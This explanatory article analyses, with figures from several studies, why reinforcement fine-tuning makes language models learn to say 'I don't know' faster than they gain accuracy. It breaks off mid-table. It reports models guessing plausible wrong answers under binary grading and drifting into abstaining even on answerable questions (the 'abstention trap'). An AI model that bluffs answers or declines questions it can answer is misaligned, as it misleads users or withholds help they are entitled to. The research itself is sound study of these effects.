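# Why language models learn to abstain faster than they gain knowledge during reinforcement fine-tuning

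## Abstention, knowledge and reinforcement fine-tuning defined

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model answers each training question several times, a grader scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers give credit for the response "I don't know". The model then often starts giving that response within tens of training steps, while its ability to answer correctly improves slowly or falls.

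In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A response to this question can be correct, wrong or "I don't know". A plausible wrong answer, like these three, is a hallucination. "I don't know" is an abstention: the model declines to answer because it does not have the answer, or because nobody could answer the question as posed.

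Refusal differs from abstention. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent does so because the request is harmful, and it may well have the chemistry stored in its parameters. Researchers use the word loosely. For example, *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "refusal" to mean abstention.

Each response involves two choices, whether to answer and, if so, what to answer. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) separates them by defining a "selective classifier" as a function h that picks an answer for each input and a function c that gives the probability of issuing that answer instead of abstaining. An engineer can change c without changing h. In a language model the two aren't separate, since the same parameters produce both answers and abstentions. But the distinction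 still applies to the model's behaviour, because when it abstains can change a great deal while the answers it would otherwise give stay the same.

Three measures help distinguish abstention from knowledge. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions the model answers wrongly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives figures for two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, so its coverage was 48% and its selective accuracy about 46%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, so its coverage was 99% and its selective accuracy about 24%. Accuracy over all questions, at 22% and 24%, reflects little of this difference.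 A model can raise its selective accuracy just by skipping questions it would have got wrong, so the higher figure for gpt-5-thinking-mini doesn't prove that it holds more facts.

### Why developers reward abstention

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better of the two models, which is central to Kalai and colleagues' argument. Most tests use binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess at someone's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. The proof is trivial, as they say, but the result matters because binary grading is so common. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used it, and the tenth offered only partial credit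 for expressing uncertainty.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but their scores with a one-point penalty for errors imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14%. A developer who picks models by accuracy would therefore reject the version that makes fewer errors.

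The argument is about tests and the choice between models, but it applies to training with little change, because a training reward is also a grade and the algorithm optimizes it directly. Developers who want fewer hallucinations therefore have a reason to score an abstention above a wrong answer.

### How the training loop works

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematics problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) describes it as the main method for current training with automatically checked rewards.

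A training step begins with a batch of questions. For each question the current model samples a group of responses, called rollouts. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; groups of 8 or 16 are common. A grader then gives every rollout a number, the reward. It may be a rule that compares the final answer with a stored one, or a second model that has learned to score responses. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages, which measure how much better each rollout scored than the rest of its group:

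A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in its group. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. All the tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) in a rollout get the same advantage. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change a response's probability by much in one update. The updated model then samples new groups, and the process repeats.

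In this loop, the correct answer affects the model only through the score. In supervised fine-tuning, the model would instead train on a written answer that includes the right birthday.

Mean-baseline methods such as RLOO and Dr. GRPO also subtract a group average but do not divide by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO because this division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts are right or nearly all are wrong.

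### Binary and ternary rewards

A binary reward gives wrong answers and abstentions the same score, which is lower than the score for correct answers. A ternary reward ranks correct answers above abstentions and abstentions above wrong answers. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with both kinds in *TruthRL*. Their ternary reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their binary reward is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else, while other implementations use 1 and 0. These two binary scales are equivalent under GRPO, because adding a constant to all the rewards or multiplying them by the same positive factor leaves the advantage A unchanged.

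Suppose the model produces eight rollouts for the birthday question: one correct date, five wrong dates and two abstentions. The formula gives these advantages:

| Rollouts | Binary reward | Advantage | Ternary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct | 1 | +2.65 | +1 | +2.12 |
| 5 wrong | 0 | −0.38 | −1 | −0.71 |
| 2 abstentions | 0 | −0.38 | 0 | +0.71 |

For the same rollouts, the binary reward makes abstention less likely and the ternary reward makes it more likely. Both rewards reinforce the correct date most strongly.

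### The KL penalty

Many training runs also penalize the model for moving far from its starting distribution. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses sampled from the model in training, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the current model to its probability under a reference model. The algorithm multiplies this divergence by a coefficient, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, and subtracts the result from the quantity it is maximizing.

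The reference is usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. It is easy to confuse with the slightly older copy that sampled the current group, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) distinguishes the two. Clipping limits each update relative to the recent copy, while the KL penalty applies to the model's total change from the frozen one.

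If a model at first abstained on a question one time in ten and now always does, in the same words as before, the divergence on that question is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3. With a coefficient of 0.04 applied to whole responses, the penalty is about 0.09 of a point, while an abstention scores a full point more than a wrong answer in the ternary reward above.

Some runs omit the penalty, including those of Liu and colleagues. They explain that the penalty is usually there to keep the model in the region where a learned reward model is still accurate, and that a rule that checks answers is not limited to such a region.

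### When abstaining pays

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Let a correct answer earn +1, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, and let q be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. The expected score from answering is

q · 1 + (1 − q) · (−λ) = (1 + λ)q − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when (1 + λ)q is greater than λ, that is, when

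q > λ / (1 + λ)

This is Chow's threshold. Chow's paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out the optimum rule for rejecting uncertain cases in pattern recognition. Franc and colleagues state the rule as abstaining when the expected loss from the best available answer exceeds the fixed penalty for abstaining.

With λ = 1, the ternary reward of *TruthRL*, the threshold is 0.5. With λ = 4.5, a value Che and colleagues use, it is 4.5 / 5.5, or about 0.82. A model with a 70% chance of being right should answer when λ = 1, for an expected 0.4 points, and abstain when λ = 4.5, because answering would lose 0.65 points on average. Setting λ to 0 brings back binary grading, where the threshold is zero and the model should guess whenever it has any chance of being right.

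A developer can get the same threshold by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, answering has the higher expected score when q is above t. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because people find it easier to understand.

Chow's rule describes an ideal decision-maker that knows q for every question, but the training loop never computes q. It only reinforces the rollouts that score well. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model trained on this reward drifts towards abstaining on every question, including those where q is well above the threshold.

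### Three meanings of learning knowledge

Under Chow's rule, a gain in knowledge would have to raise q. A model can do this in at least three ways, and a rise in test accuracy alone does not show which one occurred.

The model may get better at producing facts it already stores. Suppose it gives the right birthday in 30 samples out of 100 before training and in 90 afterwards. The date was already in its parameters, and training improved knowledge access. Wei and colleagues use repeated sampling to find where this kind of improvement is possible. They draw 256 responses to each training question and label the question "out-of-knowledge" if none is correct. The test is sensible, but it credits the model with knowledge too easily when a question has few possible answers. A model that picked dates uniformly at random, with no knowledge of the birthday, would have about a 50% chance of getting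 it right at least once in 256 tries.

Better reasoning can also raise accuracy. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1, which it didn't need to have stored as a fact. The question is hard partly because the model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", and spelling it out gets around that. Accuracy gains in mathematics can also come from better reasoning, so they are little evidence of whether a model has become better at recalling birthdays.

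New knowledge means facts the model did not hold before the training in question. Birthdays are the standard example because no pattern links a person to a date, so a model cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a model fresh from pretraining will hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Reinforcement fine-tuning is poorly suited to filling such gaps when the model has no documents to consult, because a rollout must produce the right date before the grader can reward it. If the model guesses uniformly among 365 dates, a group of eight rollouts will contain the right one about 2% of the time.

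## How fast abstention and accuracy change in measured training runs

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tracked both abstention and accuracy while training four models on mathematics. They took about 40,000 competition problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite some to make them unanswerable. In one problem, a number is erased from a list of consecutive integers starting at 1, and the task is to find it from the average of the rest. The rewrite leaves out the starting point, so the problem no longer has a single solution. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the rewrites by hand and judged 87% correct, so some of the training data was faulty.

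The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an answerable problem, 1 for "I don't know" on an unanswerable one, and 0 for everything else. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. In separate runs, unanswerable problems replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the training set. Each run lasted 200 steps of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO is older than GRPO and doesn't need a group of rollouts, because it compares each rollout's reward with a learned prediction of that reward.

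Before reinforcement fine-tuning, the models abstained on 0 to 20% of unanswerable test questions, averaged over three test sets. When at least 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, often reached their final abstention level within 50 steps. Qwen2.5-7B, a base model without that earlier training, took 100 to 150 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed at about 15% abstention when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and reached about 90% when 30% were.

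Accuracy changed much less. With 10% unanswerable problems in training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 85% on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, compared with 90% for the same model trained without them. Averaged over five mathematics tests, each of the four models scored about 2 to 4 points lower when trained with unanswerable problems. The three Qwen models lost most on AMC23, 7 to 10 points, but that test has only 40 questions. With 50% unanswerable problems, the losses were larger. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 45% instead of 55%, and Llama 25% instead of 36%. Those models had also trained on half as many solvable problems, which may explain part of the loss.

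All these accuracy figures compare two finished runs. They measure how much the unanswerable problems lowered accuracy, not how much a model's accuracy changed between step 0 and step 200.

### Abstention on factual questions

The models trained only on mathematics, but they also began to abstain on factual questions. On the unanswerable questions in the SelfAware dataset, such as "where are all aliens located?", Qwen2.5-7B abstained 94% of the time after training with 10% unanswerable problems and 1% of the time after training without them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 99% and 9%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge rather than just picking up surface cues.

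This test can't establish that because all 1,032 of its questions are unanswerable, so a model that answered every factual question with "I don't know" would score 100%. SelfAware also has 2,337 answerable questions, which would have exposed such a model, but Shi and colleagues report no results on them.

For mathematics, the accuracy figures limit how often a model could have abstained, because an abstention on an answerable problem counts as a miss. A model with 85% accuracy on GSM8K can have abstained on at most 15% of the problems, which rules out indiscriminate abstention on easy problems. The limit is much looser on a set of olympiad problems, where the same model scored 23% and could have abstained on up to 77%.

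SelfAware also seems to be an easy test. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) found that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct abstained on 82% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions before any abstention training. On Abstain-Test, their own broader collection, the same model abstained on 19% of the answerable questions but only 9% of the unanswerable ones, so the lack of an answer was not what triggered its abstentions there.

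Liang and colleagues measured abstention on both answerable and unanswerable questions outside their training data, with mixed results. On PopQA, which asks about facts such as a person's occupation, training raised abstention from 36% to 61% on unanswerable questions but only from 9% to 12% on answerable ones. On questions about Carnatic music, abstention rose from 40% to 46% on unanswerable questions and from 35% to 39% on answerable ones, so the model mostly just abstained a little more on everything. Learned abstention can therefore transfer selectively, but showing that it has requires measuring abstention on answerable questions as well as unanswerable ones.

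### Wrong answers fall before correct answers rise

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained MiMo-7B, a reasoning model from Xiaomi, with a variant of GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. On TriviaQA, the hallucination rate fell steeply before training step 40, while accuracy barely rose. Accuracy began to climb only after the hallucination rate had levelled off.

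After 140 steps, the hallucination rate on TriviaQA had fallen from 61.5% to 27 or 28%, depending on the version of the training, and accuracy had risen from 36.5% to between 43% and 46%. The increase in correct answers accounts for at most 9 points of the drop of about 34 in hallucinations, so most of the drop came from abstentions replacing wrong answers. On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate fell from 51% to 14% or less, while accuracy went from 1.9% to at most 2.2%. The larger accuracy gain was on TriviaQA, whose training questions were part of the training data.

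Wang and colleagues also tested whether a model still abstains when the prompt changes. They trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they left the instruction out of the test prompts, the model's score on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, so the abstention it had learned depended on the instruction. Shi and colleagues always included such an instruction in their prompts.

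Whether abstention rises or falls depends on the reward. In the *TruthRL* runs, Wei and colleagues found that abstention quickly fell to nearly zero under the binary reward but persisted under the ternary reward. The ternary reward raised the share of abstentions throughout training in groups of rollouts that had only wrong answers and abstentions, and lowered it in groups with at least one correct answer. The model didn't end up always abstaining, and Che and colleagues discuss this run as a case to reconcile with their proof.

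The table gives the results on CRAG, the question set used for training. Each abstention rate is 100% minus the percentages of correct and wrong answers.

| Model and setting | Before training: correct / abstained | Binary reward: correct / abstained | Ternary reward: correct / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from memory | 40% / 15% | 43% / 0% | 39% / 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from memory | 31% / 21% | 35% / 0% | 25% / 66% |
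| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with documents | 49% / 8% | 60% / 0% | 57% / 24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with documents | 49% / 13% | 54% / 1% | 50% / 32% |

With the ternary reward, accuracy rose only when the model could read retrieved documents. When it had to answer from memory, accuracy fell slightly for Llama and by about 6 points for Qwen. Wei and colleagues normally used another language model to grade the answers. When they used a fixed rule instead, the model appears, from its scores, to have abstained on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right.

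The size of the reward for abstaining also affects whether a model stops answering most questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for "I don't know". Before training, about 70% of the model's answers were correct. They count a run as collapsed if the model answers at most 20% of the test problems after training. No run collapsed when answering earned a higher average reward than abstaining at the start of training, but every run collapsed when the reward for abstaining was high enough by comparison.

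### Larger gains in abstention than in accuracy

Liang and colleagues report a run in which abstention and accuracy rose together. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 written examples, then trained it with GRPO for 100 steps on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. On those questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for abstaining, or 1 if it also correctly explained what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for abstaining. It received a further point for correct formatting.

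Abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 9% in the original model to 68% in the final one, while accuracy on answerable questions rose from 49% to 57%. These figures combine the supervised and reinforcement stages, but Liang and colleagues also trained versions with parts of the method removed, which makes it possible to separate the stages. Selective accuracy here covers only the answerable questions.

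| Training | Accuracy | Abstained on answerable | Selective accuracy | Abstained on unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 60.1% | 9.4% |
| Supervised only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 67.0% | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement only | 53.3% | 12.5% | 60.9% | 65.1% |
| Both | 57.2% | 20.4% | 71.9% | 68.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 67.8% | 4.4% |

After the supervised stage, reinforcement learning added 16 points of abstention and about 2 points of accuracy. Without that stage, it added 56 points of abstention and 4.5 points of accuracy. In that case, nearly all of the accuracy gain came from answering more of the answerable questions. The answers themselves were about as reliable as before, with selective accuracy rising only from 60.1% to 60.9%. Accuracy can therefore rise because a model changes when it answers and when it abstains.

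The same caution applies to the model trained without unanswerable questions. Its accuracy was 10 points higher than the full version's, but it answered almost every question, and the answers it gave were right slightly less often.

When Liang and colleagues set the penalty for needless abstention to zero, the model abstained on 82% of unanswerable questions and 36% of answerable ones. Its accuracy fell to 46%, below where it had started.

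### Training that removes abstention

Models abstain less when training rewards only correct answers. When Shi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without unanswerable problems, its abstention rate on the unanswerable word problems in the UMWP test fell from 30% to 8%. All four models they trained this way abstained less on all three unanswerable test sets, a loss their title calls the "hallucination tax." A very small reward for abstaining can have the opposite effect. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a reward of 0.05 led a search agent trained from scratch to abstain 99.9% of the time.

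In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) examined when models lose abstention during training. They assembled 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that call for abstention, including questions with false premises and questions that lack necessary details. They count pointing out a false premise or asking for clarification as abstention, as well as saying "I don't know".

Researchers tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. The 8B version started from a Llama 3.1 base model and went through supervised fine-tuning, then training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained mostly rose through the first two stages and fell after the third. But abstention on questions with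 missing context had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of such losses. The early gains may also be partly inflated, because Tülu's training data included examples from the same source as one of the tests. The checkpoints show which stages lowered abstention, but not how many training steps it took.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that fine-tuning for reasoning cut abstention by 24% on average. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 with the models these were built from. The developers of both used supervised training on reasoning written by other models, so the figure is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

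### Comparing the speeds

The table below lists the measured runs. For Shi and colleagues, the accuracy change is the average difference between training with 10% unanswerable problems and training with none. The other changes are from before to after the training described.

| Study | Model | Reward for abstaining | Steps until abstention levelled off | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
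| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1 if unanswerable, else 0 | Often under 50 | −4 |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Same | Often under 50 | −2 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Same | 100–150 | −3 |
| Shi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Same | Little learned at 10% | −2 |
| Wang and colleagues | MiMo-7B | 0.1 | About 40, going by the hallucination rate | +7 to +9 on TriviaQA |
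| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0, with −1 for errors | No count given | −1 from memory, +8 with documents |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after supervised stage | 0.3 to 1 if unanswerable, else −1 | Rose during a 100-step run | +2 |

The amount of training in a step varies between studies, so step counts alone don't measure speed. Shi and colleagues sampled 1,024 rollouts per step and divided them into four parameter updates. Liang and colleagues sampled five rollouts for each of 256 questions, or 1,280 per step, and their settings imply 16 updates per step. Fifty steps therefore meant about 51,000 rollouts and 200 updates for Shi and colleagues, and 64,000 rollouts and 800 updates for Liang and colleagues. Both studies used the same learning rate.

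Because only 10% of the problems were unanswerable, a model in the study by Shi and colleagues had seen about 5,000 rollouts on unanswerable problems by step 50, compared with about 46,000 on answerable ones. It therefore learned abstention from much less experience than the step count suggests.

Abstention on unanswerable questions can also approach 100%, because "I don't know" is the right response to all of them, while accuracy often has much less room to rise in a short run. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that reinforcement learning for accuracy alone raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points. On a shared graph, a 5-point rise looks flat beside a 60-point rise, even if both finish at the same step.

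How fast abstention changes can also depend on how often the model abstains at the start of training. *Mem-π* (2026) describes a memory system for AI agents that either generates guidance or abstains. When the system began by abstaining about half the time, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps. When it began with a near-zero probability of abstaining, the rate climbed slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the first run.

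A fairer comparison would measure how much of its own final change each curve has completed after a given number of rollouts:

F(n) = (m(n) − m(0)) / (m(N) − m(0))

Here m is the measure, such as abstention on unanswerable questions or accuracy on answerable ones, n is the number of rollouts so far, and N is the number at the end of the run. The number of rollouts a curve takes to reach F = 0.5 measures its speed. Comparing the abstention and accuracy curves within one run removes most differences in batch size, learning rate and model.

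Suppose abstention rises from 10% to 70% over a training run and accuracy rises from 49% to 57%. If they are at 40% and 53% after 30,000 rollouts, both are halfway through their total change, so neither is faster. The larger gain in abstention that Liang and colleagues found is therefore not by itself evidence that abstention changes faster. The run by Wang and colleagues is better evidence, because the hallucination rate had almost finished falling when accuracy had barely begun to rise.

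The measure has weaknesses. If accuracy is still rising when training stops, a longer run would move its halfway point later. If accuracy ends close to where it began, F is mostly noise, and the change in points is more informative. A change in coverage can also move accuracy, as Liang and colleagues' results show. Researchers could track what the model can still answer by running a forced-answer test, which removes the option to abstain, at every checkpoint.

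## Which sampled answers produce a learning signal

Under GRPO, a question's rewards change the model only if the rollouts for that question score differently. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, each one's score equals the group's average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight are correct or all eight abstain. Shi and colleagues used PPO, which doesn't rely on groups, and a model trained with it can still learn from identical rewards.

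An update also can't directly strengthen a response that the model didn't sample. If a group for the birthday question contains seven wrong dates and one abstention, the update makes the abstention more likely but doesn't reinforce the right date, even if the model would have produced it on a ninth try.

### Advantages in a group of eight

The table applies the GRPO formula to groups of eight under the ternary reward of +1, 0 and −1.

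| Correct / abstained / wrong | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of an abstention | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 8 | – | – | 0 |
| 0 / 1 / 7 | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 / 0 / 7 | +2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 / 1 / 6 | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 4 / 1 / 3 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |
| 0 / 8 / 0 | – | 0 | – |

A single abstention among seven wrong answers gets the same advantage as a single correct answer among seven wrong ones, even though the abstention's reward is only one point above the wrong answers' and the correct answer's is two points above. When a group contains just two different rewards, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between them. Methods that only subtract the mean preserve the gap, so the abstention gets an advantage of 0.875 and the correct answer gets 1.75. Che and colleagues derive the matching result for a single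 answer among abstentions. Its advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, where G is the group size. For a group of eight, √(G − 1) is √7, or about 2.65.

In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, training reinforces the correct answer more strongly than the abstention. It still reinforces the abstention, because a score of 0 is above the group's average of −0.625. Under this reward, training reinforces abstentions when a group has more wrong answers than correct ones, and discourages them when it has more correct ones.

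A lone abstention and a lone correct answer are reinforced equally, but one may occur more often than the other. Suppose that on a hard question the model abstains 6% of the time, answers correctly 1% of the time and answers wrongly 93% of the time. A group of eight responses then has a 39% chance of containing an abstention (1 − 0.94⁸) and an 8% chance of containing a correct answer (1 − 0.99⁸). About 36% of groups contain abstentions but no correct answer, 5% contain correct answers but no abstention, 3% contain both, and the remaining 56% contain only wrong answers and produce no learning signal. Abstention is therefore reinforced alone about seven times as often as the correct answer is.

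The imbalance then grows. As the model abstains more, abstentions appear in more groups, and their combined advantage within a group also rises at first. In a group of eight rollouts where all the other answers are wrong, one abstention has an advantage of 2.65, two have a combined advantage of 3.46, and four have 4.00. The total falls with more than four abstentions and reaches zero when all eight rollouts abstain.

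The same feedback makes abstention increase slowly at first when its probability is very low. In a simplified model, a single adjustable number sets the probability p of abstaining on one question, and every attempt to answer that question is wrong. When p is small, the expected update to that number is proportional to p, and the resulting change in p is proportional to p². Starting from 0.1% instead of 1% therefore makes the early increase take about ten times as long. A real network shares parameters between questions, so abstentions sampled on one question can speed up the increase on another.

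Some training recipes discard groups with identical rewards and sample new ones until the batch is full. Che and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected effect of the reward per rollout unchanged. The discarded groups contributed nothing to that effect, so replacing them produces the same drift in fewer steps. Resampling therefore won't stop a drift towards abstention.

### Groups without a correct answer

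The 6% in the example is close to a real starting point. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 6.0% of the test questions in NaturalQuestions, a set of queries people typed into Google. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 32.5%. The prompt told both models to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain.

Gao and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from each model, on NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, and sorted each group of eight by the kinds of response it contained. They set aside groups with only one kind of response and groups with only correct and wrong answers, since these carry no signal about abstaining. Groups of wrong answers and abstentions dominated the rest. In such a group, an abstention has a positive advantage if it scores even slightly higher than a wrong answer.

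They then trained both models on 19,200 NaturalQuestions questions with GRPO. The models answered from memory, without written reasoning, in at most 64 tokens. The table gives the percentages of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers on the test questions. KARL is the method Gao and colleagues propose.

| Training | Llama: correct / abstained / wrong | Qwen: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
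| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| Binary reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Ternary reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

With 64 questions per batch, abstention under the ternary reward rose rapidly to 100%. Every group then consisted of eight abstentions, and learning stopped. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". Accuracy also fell early with batches of 128 and 256, though less severely. They tried several batch sizes for the ternary runs in the table, and the models in those runs were still answering some questions at the end.

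The mix of groups can't fully explain the collapse, because the untrained model produces the same mix at every batch size. The run with batches of 64 may have collapsed because smaller batches give noisier updates, and four times as many of them per pass through the data as batches of 256. But a batch of 64 doesn't always lead to collapse. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model on 656 questions from CRAG, using the ternary reward, batches of 64 and groups of eight. After 20 steps its accuracy averaged 67% across the datasets in AbstentionBench, and a model that always abstained could not have scored that high. However, 20 steps is a short run, since one pass through Gao and colleagues' data takes 300 steps at that batch size.

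### Training answers before abstention

KARL combines a reward that depends on the other rollouts in the group with a schedule that holds back the pressure to abstain. If at least one rollout in the group is correct, the reward treats the question as within the model's knowledge, so a correct answer scores +1, and wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If no rollout is correct, an abstention scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −1.

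In the group with one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the new reward changes the abstention's advantage from +0.90 to −0.38. In the group with one abstention and seven wrong answers, the advantage stays at +2.65, even though the abstention now scores two points more than the wrong answers instead of one. So the new reward pushes the model just as strongly towards abstention in the groups that Gao and colleagues hold responsible for the trap. When they trained Llama with this reward alone, it ended with 36.0% correct answers, 50.0% abstentions and 14.0% wrong answers, much like the ternary run.

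The schedule handles those groups in two stages. During Stage I, the first half of training, half of the questions use the binary reward. Under this reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, while correct answers are still reinforced whenever they appear. The other half of the questions use the group-dependent reward, which keeps some abstentions in the model's samples. In Stage II, all questions use the group-dependent reward, and abstentions begin to replace the remaining wrong answers.

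Gao and colleagues varied the share of questions that used the binary reward in Stage I. These are the results for Llama after both stages:

| Binary share in Stage I | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| 25% | 42.4% | 35.5% | 22.1% |
| 50% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 47.0% | 13.7% |
| 100% | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

The last two rows are the best evidence in *KARL* that sampling matters. With a binary share of 75%, the model still abstained sometimes because of the remaining quarter of the questions, and Stage II brought abstention to 47%. With a binary share of 100%, abstention disappeared in Stage I. It did not return in Stage II, even though Stage II rewarded it as much as in the 75% run, because the model no longer sampled any abstentions that the reward could reinforce.

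Stage II lowers accuracy more than Gao and colleagues suggest when they describe it as turning errors into abstentions while largely preserving accuracy. When they used Stage I for the whole run, Llama ended with 50.6% correct answers, 18.0% abstentions and 31.4% errors. Switching to Stage II halfway reduced errors by about 15 points and correct answers by 8, or roughly one correct answer lost for every two errors avoided. Compared with the untrained model, KARL raised accuracy on NaturalQuestions by 4 points for Llama and 3 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, which was not in the training data, Llama's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 67.9%, while its hallucination rate fell from 27.1% to 8.6%.

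Group size matters because KARL uses the group to estimate what the model knows. If the model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, a group of four rollouts has a 41% chance of containing no correct answer, in which case the reward favours abstaining. The chance falls to 17% with eight rollouts and 3% with 16. With groups of four, Llama ended up answering 32.2% of questions correctly and abstaining on 56.8%. Groups of 16 did about as well as groups of eight but required twice as much sampling.

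The choice of training questions can also keep abstention from growing. Gao and colleagues trained one model only on questions that the original Llama got right about 90% of the time. It ended with 0.5% abstentions and 51.0% wrong answers. Nearly every group of sampled answers contained a correct one, so the model almost never gained by abstaining. Training on hard questions, which the original Llama got right about 10% of the time, gave nearly the same result as training on the ordinary mixture.

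### A race between searching and stopping

Gao and colleagues' models wrote short answers from memory, so answering took little more effort than abstaining. Answering takes much more effort in *To Answer or to Abstain*, where an agent that uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct searches Wikipedia for up to 20 turns to answer questions that combine several facts. One such question is how many miles of highway there are in the city where the Yongle Emperor greeted the recipient of an edict. The agent ends with either a short answer and its sources or "not enough information".

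The researchers trained the agent using GRPO with groups of 16 sampled answers and no KL penalty. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored 0, and an abstention scored a fixed amount that they varied between runs. Some runs started from the general-purpose model. Others started after a supervised warm-up on 5,000 successful search records from a larger model, GPT-oss-120b. After the warm-up but before reinforcement learning, the agent answered 53.0% of the test questions correctly and never abstained.

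| Start | Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% |
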